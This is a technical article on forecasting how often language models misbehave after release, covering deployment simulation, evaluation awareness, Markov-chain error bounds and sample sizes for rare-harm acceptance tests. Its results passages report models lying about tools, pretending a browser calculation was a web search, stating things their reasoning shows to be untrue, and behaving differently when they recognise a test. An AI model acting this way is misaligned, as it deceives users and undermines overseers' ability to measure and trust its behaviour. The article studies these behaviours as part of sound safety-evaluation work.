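Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common, comparing it with Challenging Prompts on disallowed content across three releases. Among the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses involved extremism, where the test found a rate of 0% for every model, so its results showed no direction of change. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the gap was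 narrower, with the simulation right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger. The table shows forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranging from very good to very poor, with the previous model's rates for comparison. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

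| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

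Their main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast better than simply assuming that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. The data did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the counts they later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), mainly because of its large errors on untrue statements and calculator hacking. A second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the rates predicted from Challenging Prompts. It did so in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count this result as confirmation.

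The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, because a company most needs to know about large changes. But a tester can't tell before release which categories will change that much, and the 92% figure for direction has the same limitation.

The method can also find new problems. The automated search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The method is much weaker for very rare harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and treats it as an addition to red-teaming.

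### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because users of the new model send different prefixes. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors after GPT-5.4's release. They first had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. The model and prefixes then matched real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the environment. To isolate the effect of using old prefixes, they compared the simulated rates on GPT-5.4's prefixes with those on GPT-5.2's.

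The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed the software.

Tools are harder to reproduce, because web pages and files change, and an untested model could do damage if it acted on live systems. One solution is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. The team tried this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, then asked a judge model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access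 to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI reports that this has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Reweighting can't correct for it, because the weights only adjust how much each input counts, while evaluation awareness can change the chance that a given input produces harm.

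To measure evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues first gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". This measures how recognisable a conversation is as a test, not whether the model that wrote the replies recognised it as one.

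They therefore also examined the model's reasoning. It included a statement that the model was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of conversations in two groups of traditional alignment tests. Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those tests. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Replaying conversations thus removes most of the obvious clues that the model is being tested, although a model could still behave differently for reasons that never appear in its written reasoning.

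### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside testers usually have no access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they also correctly identified from the WildChat data which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%.

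*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with two additional models, found more serious limits. In that study, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Reweighting would not help much, because long tasks with tools are almost absent from WildChat.

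### One step of the new chain from the old distribution

Even with a perfect environment, deployment simulation would not measure exactly the rate that users will experience. Treat a service's turns as a Markov chain whose state is the current prefix. In one step, the model replies and the next user message arrives. Replacing the model changes the transition probabilities, because people respond differently to different replies. If both chains have stationary distributions, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$, then

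$$\text{forecast}=\sum_x \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\,h_{\text{new}}(x),\qquad \text{rate in use}=\sum_x \pi_{\text{new}}(x)\,h_{\text{new}}(x).$$

The simulation takes one step of the new chain from the old chain's distribution, so it captures how the new model handles existing situations but misses any change in how often those situations arise. For example, if the new model is easier to persuade, users may pressure it more often, and the old prefixes will contain too few of these attempts.

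Perturbation theory, which studies how a chain's long-run behaviour responds to small changes in its transition probabilities, limits the size of this error. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all prefixes, between the two chains' distributions for the next state. Let $m$ be the old chain's mixing time, and let $P_{\text{old}}^m$ and $P_{\text{new}}^m$ stand for $m$ steps of each chain. Since each stationary distribution is unchanged by its own chain,

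$$\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}=\pi_{\text{new}}\big(P_{\text{new}}^m-P_{\text{old}}^m\big)+\big(\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\big)P_{\text{old}}^m.$$

Each step adds at most $\delta$ to the difference between the chains, so the first term on the right contributes at most $m\delta$. Because $m$ is the mixing time, the old chain's distributions from any two starts are within 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 of each other after $m$ steps. The second term therefore contributes at most half of the original distance. Rearranging gives

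$$\text{distance between } \pi_{\text{new}} \text{ and } \pi_{\text{old}}\;\le\; 2\,m\,\delta.$$

This is a special case of a bound that Mitrophanov (2005) proves in *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*. The forecast error is at most this distance times the new model's highest chance of harm on any prefix. When the chain mixes slowly, a tiny change per turn can therefore become a large change in the long run.

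For example, suppose that in both the fast and slow chains from the first section, the new model adds 0.0001 to the chance that an ordinary turn leads to a pressured one. Suppose also that it still gives a harmful reply in one in a thousand pressured turns.

| | Fast chain | Slow chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing time with the old model | 6 turns | 667 turns |
| Pressured share with the old model | 5% | 5% |
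| Pressured share with the new model | 5.05% | 9.52% |
| Largest change that the bound allows | 0.12 percentage points | 13.3 percentage points |
| Forecast from old prefixes, per 100,000 turns | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rate in use, per 100,000 turns | 5.05 | 9.5 |

The forecast is almost exact for the fast chain and too low by nearly half for the slow one.

Short conversations limit the absolute size of the error. Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024), in *Perturbations of Markov Chains*, show that two chains with the same starting point are at most $n\delta$ apart after $n$ steps. For ten turns of the slow chain, that is 0.1 percentage points. Because harmful outputs are rare, a forecast can still be wrong by a large factor within this bound. After ten turns from an ordinary start, about 0.1% of conversations are pressured with the old model and 0.2% with the new one, so the rate of harm at that point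 has doubled.

The bound is also uninformative if the state is the exact text. Two models rarely write the same long reply word for word, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound allows any change. It becomes useful only with coarser states, such as ordinary and pressured, or with a distance that is small between similar conversations, which Rudolf and colleagues recommend for this reason. Nobody has estimated $\delta$ for a real service using either approach.

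Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns instead of one brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. Slow mixing would produce the same result, so this doesn't establish that the new model has little effect on later prefixes. Starting from old prefixes, five simulated turns would raise the pressured share from 5% to 5.05% in the slow chain, which eventually reaches 9.52%, and to 5.03% in the fast chain, which is then close to its final value. A test would not detect either change, especially if the environment introduced large errors.

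Their comparison of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's prefixes is better evidence because it directly measures the difference between the two sums above, using messages people sent to the new model. It therefore includes effects that build up over many turns. For these two models, the difference was at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities or tools, because its users may start giving it tasks that hardly appear in the old logs. A company could check by first releasing such a model to a small group and repeating the comparison on their conversations, provided the group uses the model as later users will.

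## How many independent samples a rare event needs

Suppose a company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations with its model contain a harmful output. If the tested conversations are independent and represent real use, and the grader makes no mistakes, finding no harmful outputs in about 300,000 of them would support the claim.

### The zero-failure test

A system passes a zero-failure test only if no harmful output occurs in a number of samples fixed in advance. If the rate of harmful conversations is $p$, then $n$ independent conversations are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The testers want a model exactly at the limit of the claim to pass with probability at most $\delta$, so they need

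$$e^{-np}\le\delta,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 2.996, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 conversations. For 99% confidence, it requires about 461,000. A model with twice the permitted rate would pass the 300,000-conversation test only about once in 400 attempts.

By the same formula, if $n$ independent samples contain no harmful output, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples larger than 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3% at that confidence.

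The formula counts independent samples, so it doesn't apply directly to neighbouring turns of one conversation or to repeated replies to one prompt.

The confidence level describes how rarely the test passes a bad model, not how likely it is that a model that passed meets the claim. Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which 99 are harmful in exactly 1 in 100,000 conversations and one is never harmful. About five of the 99 will pass by luck, along with the harmless one, so about five of the six models that pass don't meet the claim. Retesting also makes a false pass more likely. If ten successive versions of a model are all exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

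### Allowing some failures

Models that are safer than claimed often fail a zero-failure test. If the claimed rate is 10 harmful conversations per million, a model with a true rate of 2 per million will still produce at least one harmful conversation in a test of 300,000 about 45% of the time.

Testers can reduce this risk by drawing a larger sample and allowing a few harmful conversations. ASTM's *E3291-21* (2022), an engineering guide to reliability tests, lists the number of failures allowed alongside sample size and confidence. If the testers allow $k$ harmful conversations, a model at the limit should produce $k$ or fewer only 5% of the time. The count approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda=np$, so they solve

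$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\dots+\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}\right)=0.05.$$

The solution is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. Dividing the solution by $p$ gives the sample size. For the company's claim, the options compare as follows.

| Harmful conversations allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of failing if twice as good as the claim | If five times as good | If ten times as good |
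|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 78% | 45% | 26% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 69% | 25% | 8% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 61% | 13% | 3% |
| 4 | 915,000 | 48% | 4% | under 1% |

The testers must choose a row before they start. Suppose they find one harmful conversation in 300,000, extend the sample to 474,000 and apply the rule for one failure. A model at the limit then has two chances to pass, and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

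Estimating a rate takes more data than showing it is below a limit. The number of harmful conversations in a sample has a mean of $np$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$, so it falls within $1.96\sqrt{np}$ of its mean about 95% of the time. For that margin to be half the mean, $np$ must be $(1.96/0.5)^2$, or about 15.4. The next table gives sample sizes for other rates at 95% confidence.

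| Rate | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed | Estimate within ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 | 15,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 154,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 | 1.54 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 6.3 million | 15.4 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47.4 million | 63 million | 154 million |

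### Exact intervals for small counts

Suppose testers find three harmful conversations in 300,000. The best estimate of the rate is 1 per 100,000, but the count could easily have been one or six. The exact 95% binomial interval runs from 0.21 to 2.9 per 100,000. If the true rate were at the upper end, only 2.5% of tests would find three or fewer harmful conversations. If it were at the lower end, only 2.5% would find three or more. Whatever the true rate, intervals built this way contain it in at least 95% of tests.

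An acceptance test needs only an upper limit, so the testers can put the whole 5% error probability on that side. If none of the $n$ conversations is harmful, the upper limit is then $3.00/n$ (the rule of three), compared with $3.69/n$ for the two-sided interval.

The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. For three harmful conversations it runs from −0.13 to 2.1 per 100,000, although a rate can't be negative. For no harmful conversations it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known to be zero. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, conclude that the usual textbook advice on when this interval is safe can't be trusted. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones.

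These alternatives are often shorter than the exact interval, but they don't guarantee 95% coverage at every rate, which matters for an acceptance test. With no harmful conversations, the one-sided 95% Jeffreys limit is about $1.92/n$, so 192,000 clean conversations would appear to support the claim. A model exactly at the limit would produce such a sample about 15% of the time, three times as often as the company intended.

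### What the limit permits in use

If the service handles 2 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 20 harmful conversations a day, or 7,300 a year. A model that passes the test may have a much lower rate, but the test does not rule out rates just below 1 in 100,000. Every 3.6 hours, the service handles as many conversations as the whole test contained.

A company that wanted to show a rate below one harmful conversation a day would need a limit of 1 in 2 million, which takes 6 million clean conversations, or three days of traffic. The same relation holds for a service of any size. Showing a rate below one harmful conversation a year takes about three years of clean traffic.

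### Grader error

Real graders flag some clean conversations (false positives) and miss some harmful ones. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags.

Suppose the grader flags 0.1% of clean conversations, and the true rate of harm is 1 in 100,000. A sample of 300,000 will contain about three harmful conversations and 300 false alarms. Even a harmless model would almost certainly fail the test. People or a more accurate grader therefore have to recheck every flagged conversation, which is manageable for a few hundred.

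Rechecking flagged conversations doesn't recover the harmful ones that the grader missed. If the grader catches 80% of harmful conversations, the rate of confirmed harm is $0.8p$, and the zero-failure test needs $300{,}000/0.8$, or 375,000, conversations. The 80% is itself an estimate. If the grader caught 80 of 100 known harmful conversations, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 71% to 87%. A cautious tester would plan for 71% and draw about 420,000 conversations.

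Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations is a poor way to measure the grader's sensitivity when harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 missed harmful conversation in 1,000, which is 100 times the company's limit. Testers therefore have to measure sensitivity on known harmful examples, such as past incidents or red-team successes, and assume that the grader catches the new model's failures equally often.

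That assumption can fail badly. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 simulated conversations, the agent's automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, the gate catches at most about 13% of such defects. It missed them mostly because it was poorly designed. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so it did not use the output of a judge model that had reported suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. With a sensitivity of 13%, the company's acceptance test would need 2.3 million clean conversations. Testers can check for such faults by inserting known harmful conversations into the sample and confirming that each one appears in the final count.

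### Correcting the rate instead of rechecking

A statistical correction can replace rechecking when the event is common. Let $a$ be the share of conversations that the grader flags, $s$ its sensitivity, $f$ its false-positive rate and $r$ the true rate. The flagged conversations consist of true and false positives, so $a=sr+f(1-r)$. Solving for $r$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening and which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents in this form for failure rates:

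$$r=\frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

At low rates, the top of this fraction is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. In the example with $f=0.1\%$ and $s=80\%$, the grader flags about 302 of 300,000 conversations, and only 2.4 of those flags come from real harm. The total typically varies by about 17 in either direction by chance. The corrected rate therefore has a standard error of about 7 per 100,000, seven times the rate itself, and it comes out negative in more than 40% of tests. Estimating the rate to within 50% would take about 240 million conversations, compared with 1.54 million for a perfect grader.

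These figures assume that the testers know $f$ exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. By that formula, people would have to label about 16 million clean conversations to shrink the uncertainty in $f$ alone to the size of the rate, and testers who could label that many would not need the automatic grader.

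Some researchers set negative corrected rates to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to identify similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers, does so whenever the flagged share is below the estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%. In a safety test, this rule could lead to a reported rate of zero for a harm that is real but rare. Zhang and colleagues point out that a grader that flags nothing causes the same problem, because no correction can recover the defects it missed.

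A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by $s-f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on the other can reverse which model looks better.

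### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

The same arithmetic applies to flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose failure probability must be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a single failure would still be 114 years. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

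Testing takes less time when it can run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives only one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. Testers can also save time with language models by running many conversations in parallel. But supporting a claim of fewer than one harmful conversation in a billion would still require 3 billion harmless ones, or about four years of traffic at 2 million a day.

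Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief about the failure rate with test results. They show that if testers start with no useful prior belief and see no failure in a period $t_0$, the chance of no failure in a further period $t$ is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours. The formula also applies to conversations, so after 300,000 clean ones, the chance that the next day's 2 million are all clean is only 13%.

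A strong prior belief would reduce the testing needed, but it requires evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources and found each too weak for the strictest requirements:

- **A good record.** If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, again starting from no useful prior belief. Ten successes give 92%.
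- **Finding and fixing faults.** Common faults appear first, so later repairs help less. In one command and control system, raising the average time to failure 3.7-fold took nearly 12 times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Redundancy is another possibility. If three separately written programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that testers can't verify this independence without observing failures as rare as the ones they want to rule out. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.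 One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

The same problem arises when a company adds a safety filter to a model. Suppose the model produces harmful output in 1 in 1,000 conversations and the filter misses 1% of a standard set of harmful texts. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000, but only if the filter does equally well on this model's own harmful outputs. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of them, testers would need the filter to catch all of about 300 such outputs. Collecting those would take about 300,000 conversations, as many as testing the model and filter together would take.

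### What engineers proposed instead

One proposal was to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which safety assessments may never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further protection. For a language model, this would mean limiting what a harmful output can do, for example by requiring a person to approve an agent's irreversible actions.

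Another was to build systems that are easier to check. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, calls for designs that suit formal proof, have few interacting parts and fail in simple ways. Large language models are far from this ideal, but some calculations can replace sampling. *BEAVER*, by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the chance that a model's reply to a given prompt breaks a rule. The program explores the most probable replies first, and the gap between the bounds is the total probability of the replies it hasn't explored. With the same computing budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. But each pair of bounds covers only one prompt. Even if the calculation proved that $n$ randomly drawn prompts never lead to harm, up to $3/n$ of the prompts in real use could still lead to harm every time.

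Aviation authorities instead certified software on evidence of good development practice, without a numerical limit on software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this does not demonstrate the required failure rate. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they add that they never meant to set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible, so more of the remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the method of judging outputs, which for a language model is the grader.

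They also suggest that some systems could start operating under a less strict requirement, with an open decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Experience in use can then support stronger claims. At 2 million conversations a day, 15 days without a harmful one would support an upper limit of 1 in 10 million, if the grader checks every conversation and misses nothing, and the rate stays constant.

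## How dependence between turns raises the sample needed

The sample sizes in the previous section assume independent samples. Separate conversations are usually independent, but turns within a single conversation are not, and neither are the turns of an agent that works for weeks in one context. If such an agent goes wrong, it may produce ten harmful outputs in a short stretch, which together give little more information about its long-run rate than the first one alone. The number of extra turns a tester needs depends on how long these bad stretches last and how many harmful outputs each one contains.

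### Two agents with the same rate of harm

A regime is a condition that persists for many turns and has its own rate of harm. Suppose an agent's context is always in one of two regimes. In the ordinary regime, its outputs are never harmful. In the drifted regime, where the agent has, for example, accepted a false premise, some of its outputs are harmful. The table describes two such agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
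|---|---|---|
| Chance that an ordinary turn leads to a drifted one | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Chance that a drifted turn leads to an ordinary one | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long-run share of drifted turns | 0.99% | 0.02% |
| Chance of harm in a drifted turn | 1% | 50% |
| Long-run rate of harm, per 100,000 turns | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Relaxation time (defined below) | 19.8 turns | 20.0 turns |
| Mixing time | 27 turns | 28 turns |

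Models A and B both produce harmful outputs on about 1 in 10,000 turns, and both stay drifted for 20 turns on average. A drifts fifty times as often as B, but while drifted, B produces harmful outputs at fifty times A's rate.

Let $p$ be the chance of entering drift and $q$ the chance of leaving it. As with the pressured turns in the first section, each turn multiplies the distance from the long-run share by $\lambda = 1-p-q$, here about 0.95. The spectral gap is $\gamma = 1-\lambda$, and the relaxation time is $1/\gamma$. For a chain with more states, $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is always 1.

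Equivalently, at each turn the context keeps its regime with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a new one at random from the stationary distribution. The regimes at two turns $k$ apart are therefore linked only if no new draw happens between them, which has probability $\lambda^k$.

### The variance of a time average

Let $I_t$ be 1 if turn $t$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $r$ be the long-run rate. The tester estimates $r$ by the average of $I_1,\dots,I_n$. If the chain starts in its stationary distribution, the variance of this average is

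$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} I_t\Big)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(I_s,I_t)=\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho_k\Big],$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between the verdicts on two turns $k$ apart. The factor $1-k/n$ appears because a sample of $n$ turns has only $n-k$ pairs at that distance, and the 2 appears because the double sum counts each pair twice.

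For independent turns every $\rho_k$ is zero, and the bracket equals 1. For dependent turns, once the sample is much longer than the chain's memory, the bracket is close to

$$\tau = 1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k .$$

The variance inflation, $\tau$, is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance. For $n$ turns, the effective sample size is $n/\tau$, the number of independent turns that would give the same precision. *Effective sample size*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Stan, gives the same definition and notes that the effective sample can be larger than the real one when some correlations are negative. Testers of rare harm can't expect much help from negative correlations, because two events that each have probability $r$ can't have a correlation below $-r/(1-r)$, which is about −0.0001 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

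For the two agents, the correlations follow from the chance of a new draw. Let $\pi$ be the share of drifted turns and $h$ the chance of harm in one, so that $r=\pi h$. Two turns $k$ apart are both drifted with probability $\pi\,[\lambda^k+(1-\lambda^k)\pi]$. Multiplying by $h^2$ gives the probability that both are harmful, and subtracting $r^2$ gives the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(I_0,I_k)=h^2\pi(1-\pi)\lambda^k,\qquad \rho_k=\frac{h(1-\pi)}{1-\pi h}\,\lambda^k\approx h\lambda^k .$$

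The powers of $\lambda$ add up to $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, or about 19, so

$$\tau\approx 1+\frac{2h\lambda}{1-\lambda}\approx 1+38h .$$

Without the approximation, the variance inflation is 1.37 for A and 20 for B. At this rate, an estimate within ±50% takes about 154,000 independent turns, which rises to 211,000 turns from A and 3.1 million from B.

If the tester stopped at 154,000 turns of B, the effective sample size would be only 7,700. The sample would still contain 15 harmful outputs on average, but they would come from an average of about 1.5 bad stretches, and 23% of such samples would contain no harmful output.

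Grading only some of the turns reduces the amount of grading, but the agent must run for longer. If the tester grades every 60th turn of B, the graded turns are nearly independent, with an inflation of 1.05, and about 161,000 of them are enough. But the agent must then run for 9.7 million turns, three times as many as when the tester grades every turn.

### What the spectral gap guarantees

A tester who doesn't know $h$ can still limit the inflation. For a stationary reversible chain, Paulin proves that

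$$\operatorname{Var}\big(I_1+\dots+I_n\big)\le\frac{2nV}{\gamma},$$

where $V$ is the variance of a single verdict. The inflation is therefore at most $2/\gamma$, which is about 40 for both agents. Without any knowledge of $h$, a tester could plan for 40 times the independent sample, or about 6.1 million turns.

A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from any state $x$ to any state $y$ as often as from $y$ to $x$, so a recording of it played backwards would look statistically the same. Every irreducible chain with two states is reversible, because in the long run it must move from one state to the other as often as it moves back. Adding the grader's verdict to the state keeps the chain reversible and leaves the gap unchanged.

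The limit of 40 could not be much lower. Jiang, Sun and Fan (2018), in *Bernstein's inequality for general Markov chains*, consider a chain that either stays where it is or draws a fresh state, as the regimes of A and B do. For quantities that depend only on the state, the inflation is exactly $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, which is 39 here. An agent that did harm in every drifted turn would have this inflation. B's is about half as large and A's is close to 1, although all three agents would have almost the same relaxation time. The mixing time therefore limits the inflation but does not determine it.

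Real conversations are probably not reversible. A user might push a model a little further at each turn and then suddenly give up, and played backwards this would look quite different. For such chains, Paulin introduces the pseudo spectral gap,

$$\gamma_{\text{ps}}=\max_{k\ge1}\ \frac{\text{spectral gap of }(P^*)^kP^k}{k},$$

where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities and $P^*$ describes the same chain run backwards in time. The variance of the sum is then at most $4nV/\gamma_{\text{ps}}$.

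The maximum over $k$ matters because some chains have a gap of zero at $k=1$ but a positive gap at a larger $k$. One of Paulin's examples is a chain whose state is the last two tosses of a fair coin. With $k=1$ the gap is zero, because each state shares one toss with the next. After two steps both tosses are new, so with $k=2$ the gap is 1, and $\gamma_{\text{ps}}$ is 1/2.

Paulin also relates both gaps to the mixing time. The results below are for a chain with finitely many states, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the stationary probability of the rarest state. In the reversible case, the upper bound on the mixing time uses the absolute spectral gap $\gamma^*$, which also accounts for negative eigenvalues. For A and B, $\gamma^*$ equals $\gamma$.

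| | Reversible chain | Any chain |
|---|---|---|
| Variance inflation is at most | $2/\gamma$ | $4/\gamma_{\text{ps}}$ |
| Reciprocal of the gap is at most | $1+t_{\text{mix}}/\ln 2$ | $2\,t_{\text{mix}}$ |
| Mixing time is at most | $\dfrac{2\ln2+\ln(1/\pi_{\min})}{2\gamma^*}$ | $\dfrac{1+2\ln2+\ln(1/\pi_{\min})}{\gamma_{\text{ps}}}$ |

Each conversion loosens the guarantee. If a tester knew only that A's mixing time is 27 turns, the first two rows would limit A's inflation to 216, or to 80 if the tester also knew that the chain was reversible. A's true inflation is 1.37. In the other direction, knowing A's gap would limit A's mixing time to 59 turns. Knowing B's gap would limit B's mixing time to 99 turns, a higher limit because B's drifted regime is rarer.

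### A guarantee for every sample size

The figures of 211,000 and 3.1 million turns assume that the estimated rate approximately follows a normal distribution. A Bernstein inequality needs no such assumption. It limits the probability of a large error at every sample size, using the variance and the largest possible value of a single observation. For the number $S$ of harmful outputs in $n$ turns of a stationary reversible chain, Paulin's version gives

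$$\Pr\big(|S-nr|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{t^2\gamma}{4nV+10t}\Big).$$

For a precision of ±50%, set $t=nr/2$. Since $V$ is almost equal to $r$, the right-hand side becomes $2e^{-nr\gamma/36}$. It falls to 5% when

$$n=\frac{36\ln 40}{\gamma r}\approx\frac{133}{\gamma r},$$

or about 26 million turns for either agent. That is about 125 times what A needs and nearly nine times what B needs.

The guarantee requires a large sample partly because it must hold for the worst chain with the given gap. It is also conservative even when turns are independent. In that case, the classical Bernstein inequality requires 344,000 turns for this precision, compared with 154,000 under the normal approximation.

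The Bernstein inequality's advantage over Chebyshev's inequality is greatest when the tester wants very high confidence. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, would require 32 million turns at 95% confidence and 1.6 billion at 99.9%. The Bernstein inequality requires about 55 million at 99.9%, because its bound on the probability of a large error falls exponentially as the sample grows.

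The original proof of Paulin's inequality had a gap. It followed Lezaud in calculating the largest eigenvalue of a slightly altered transition matrix. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that this approach fails for chains on general state spaces, which may be infinite, because the altered version may have no eigenvalues. Paulin has since published a correction, in which the bound for reversible chains requires either finitely many states or an even number of observations. If there are infinitely many states and an odd number of observations, a slightly weaker bound holds. The calculation for A and B is unaffected because they have finitely many states.

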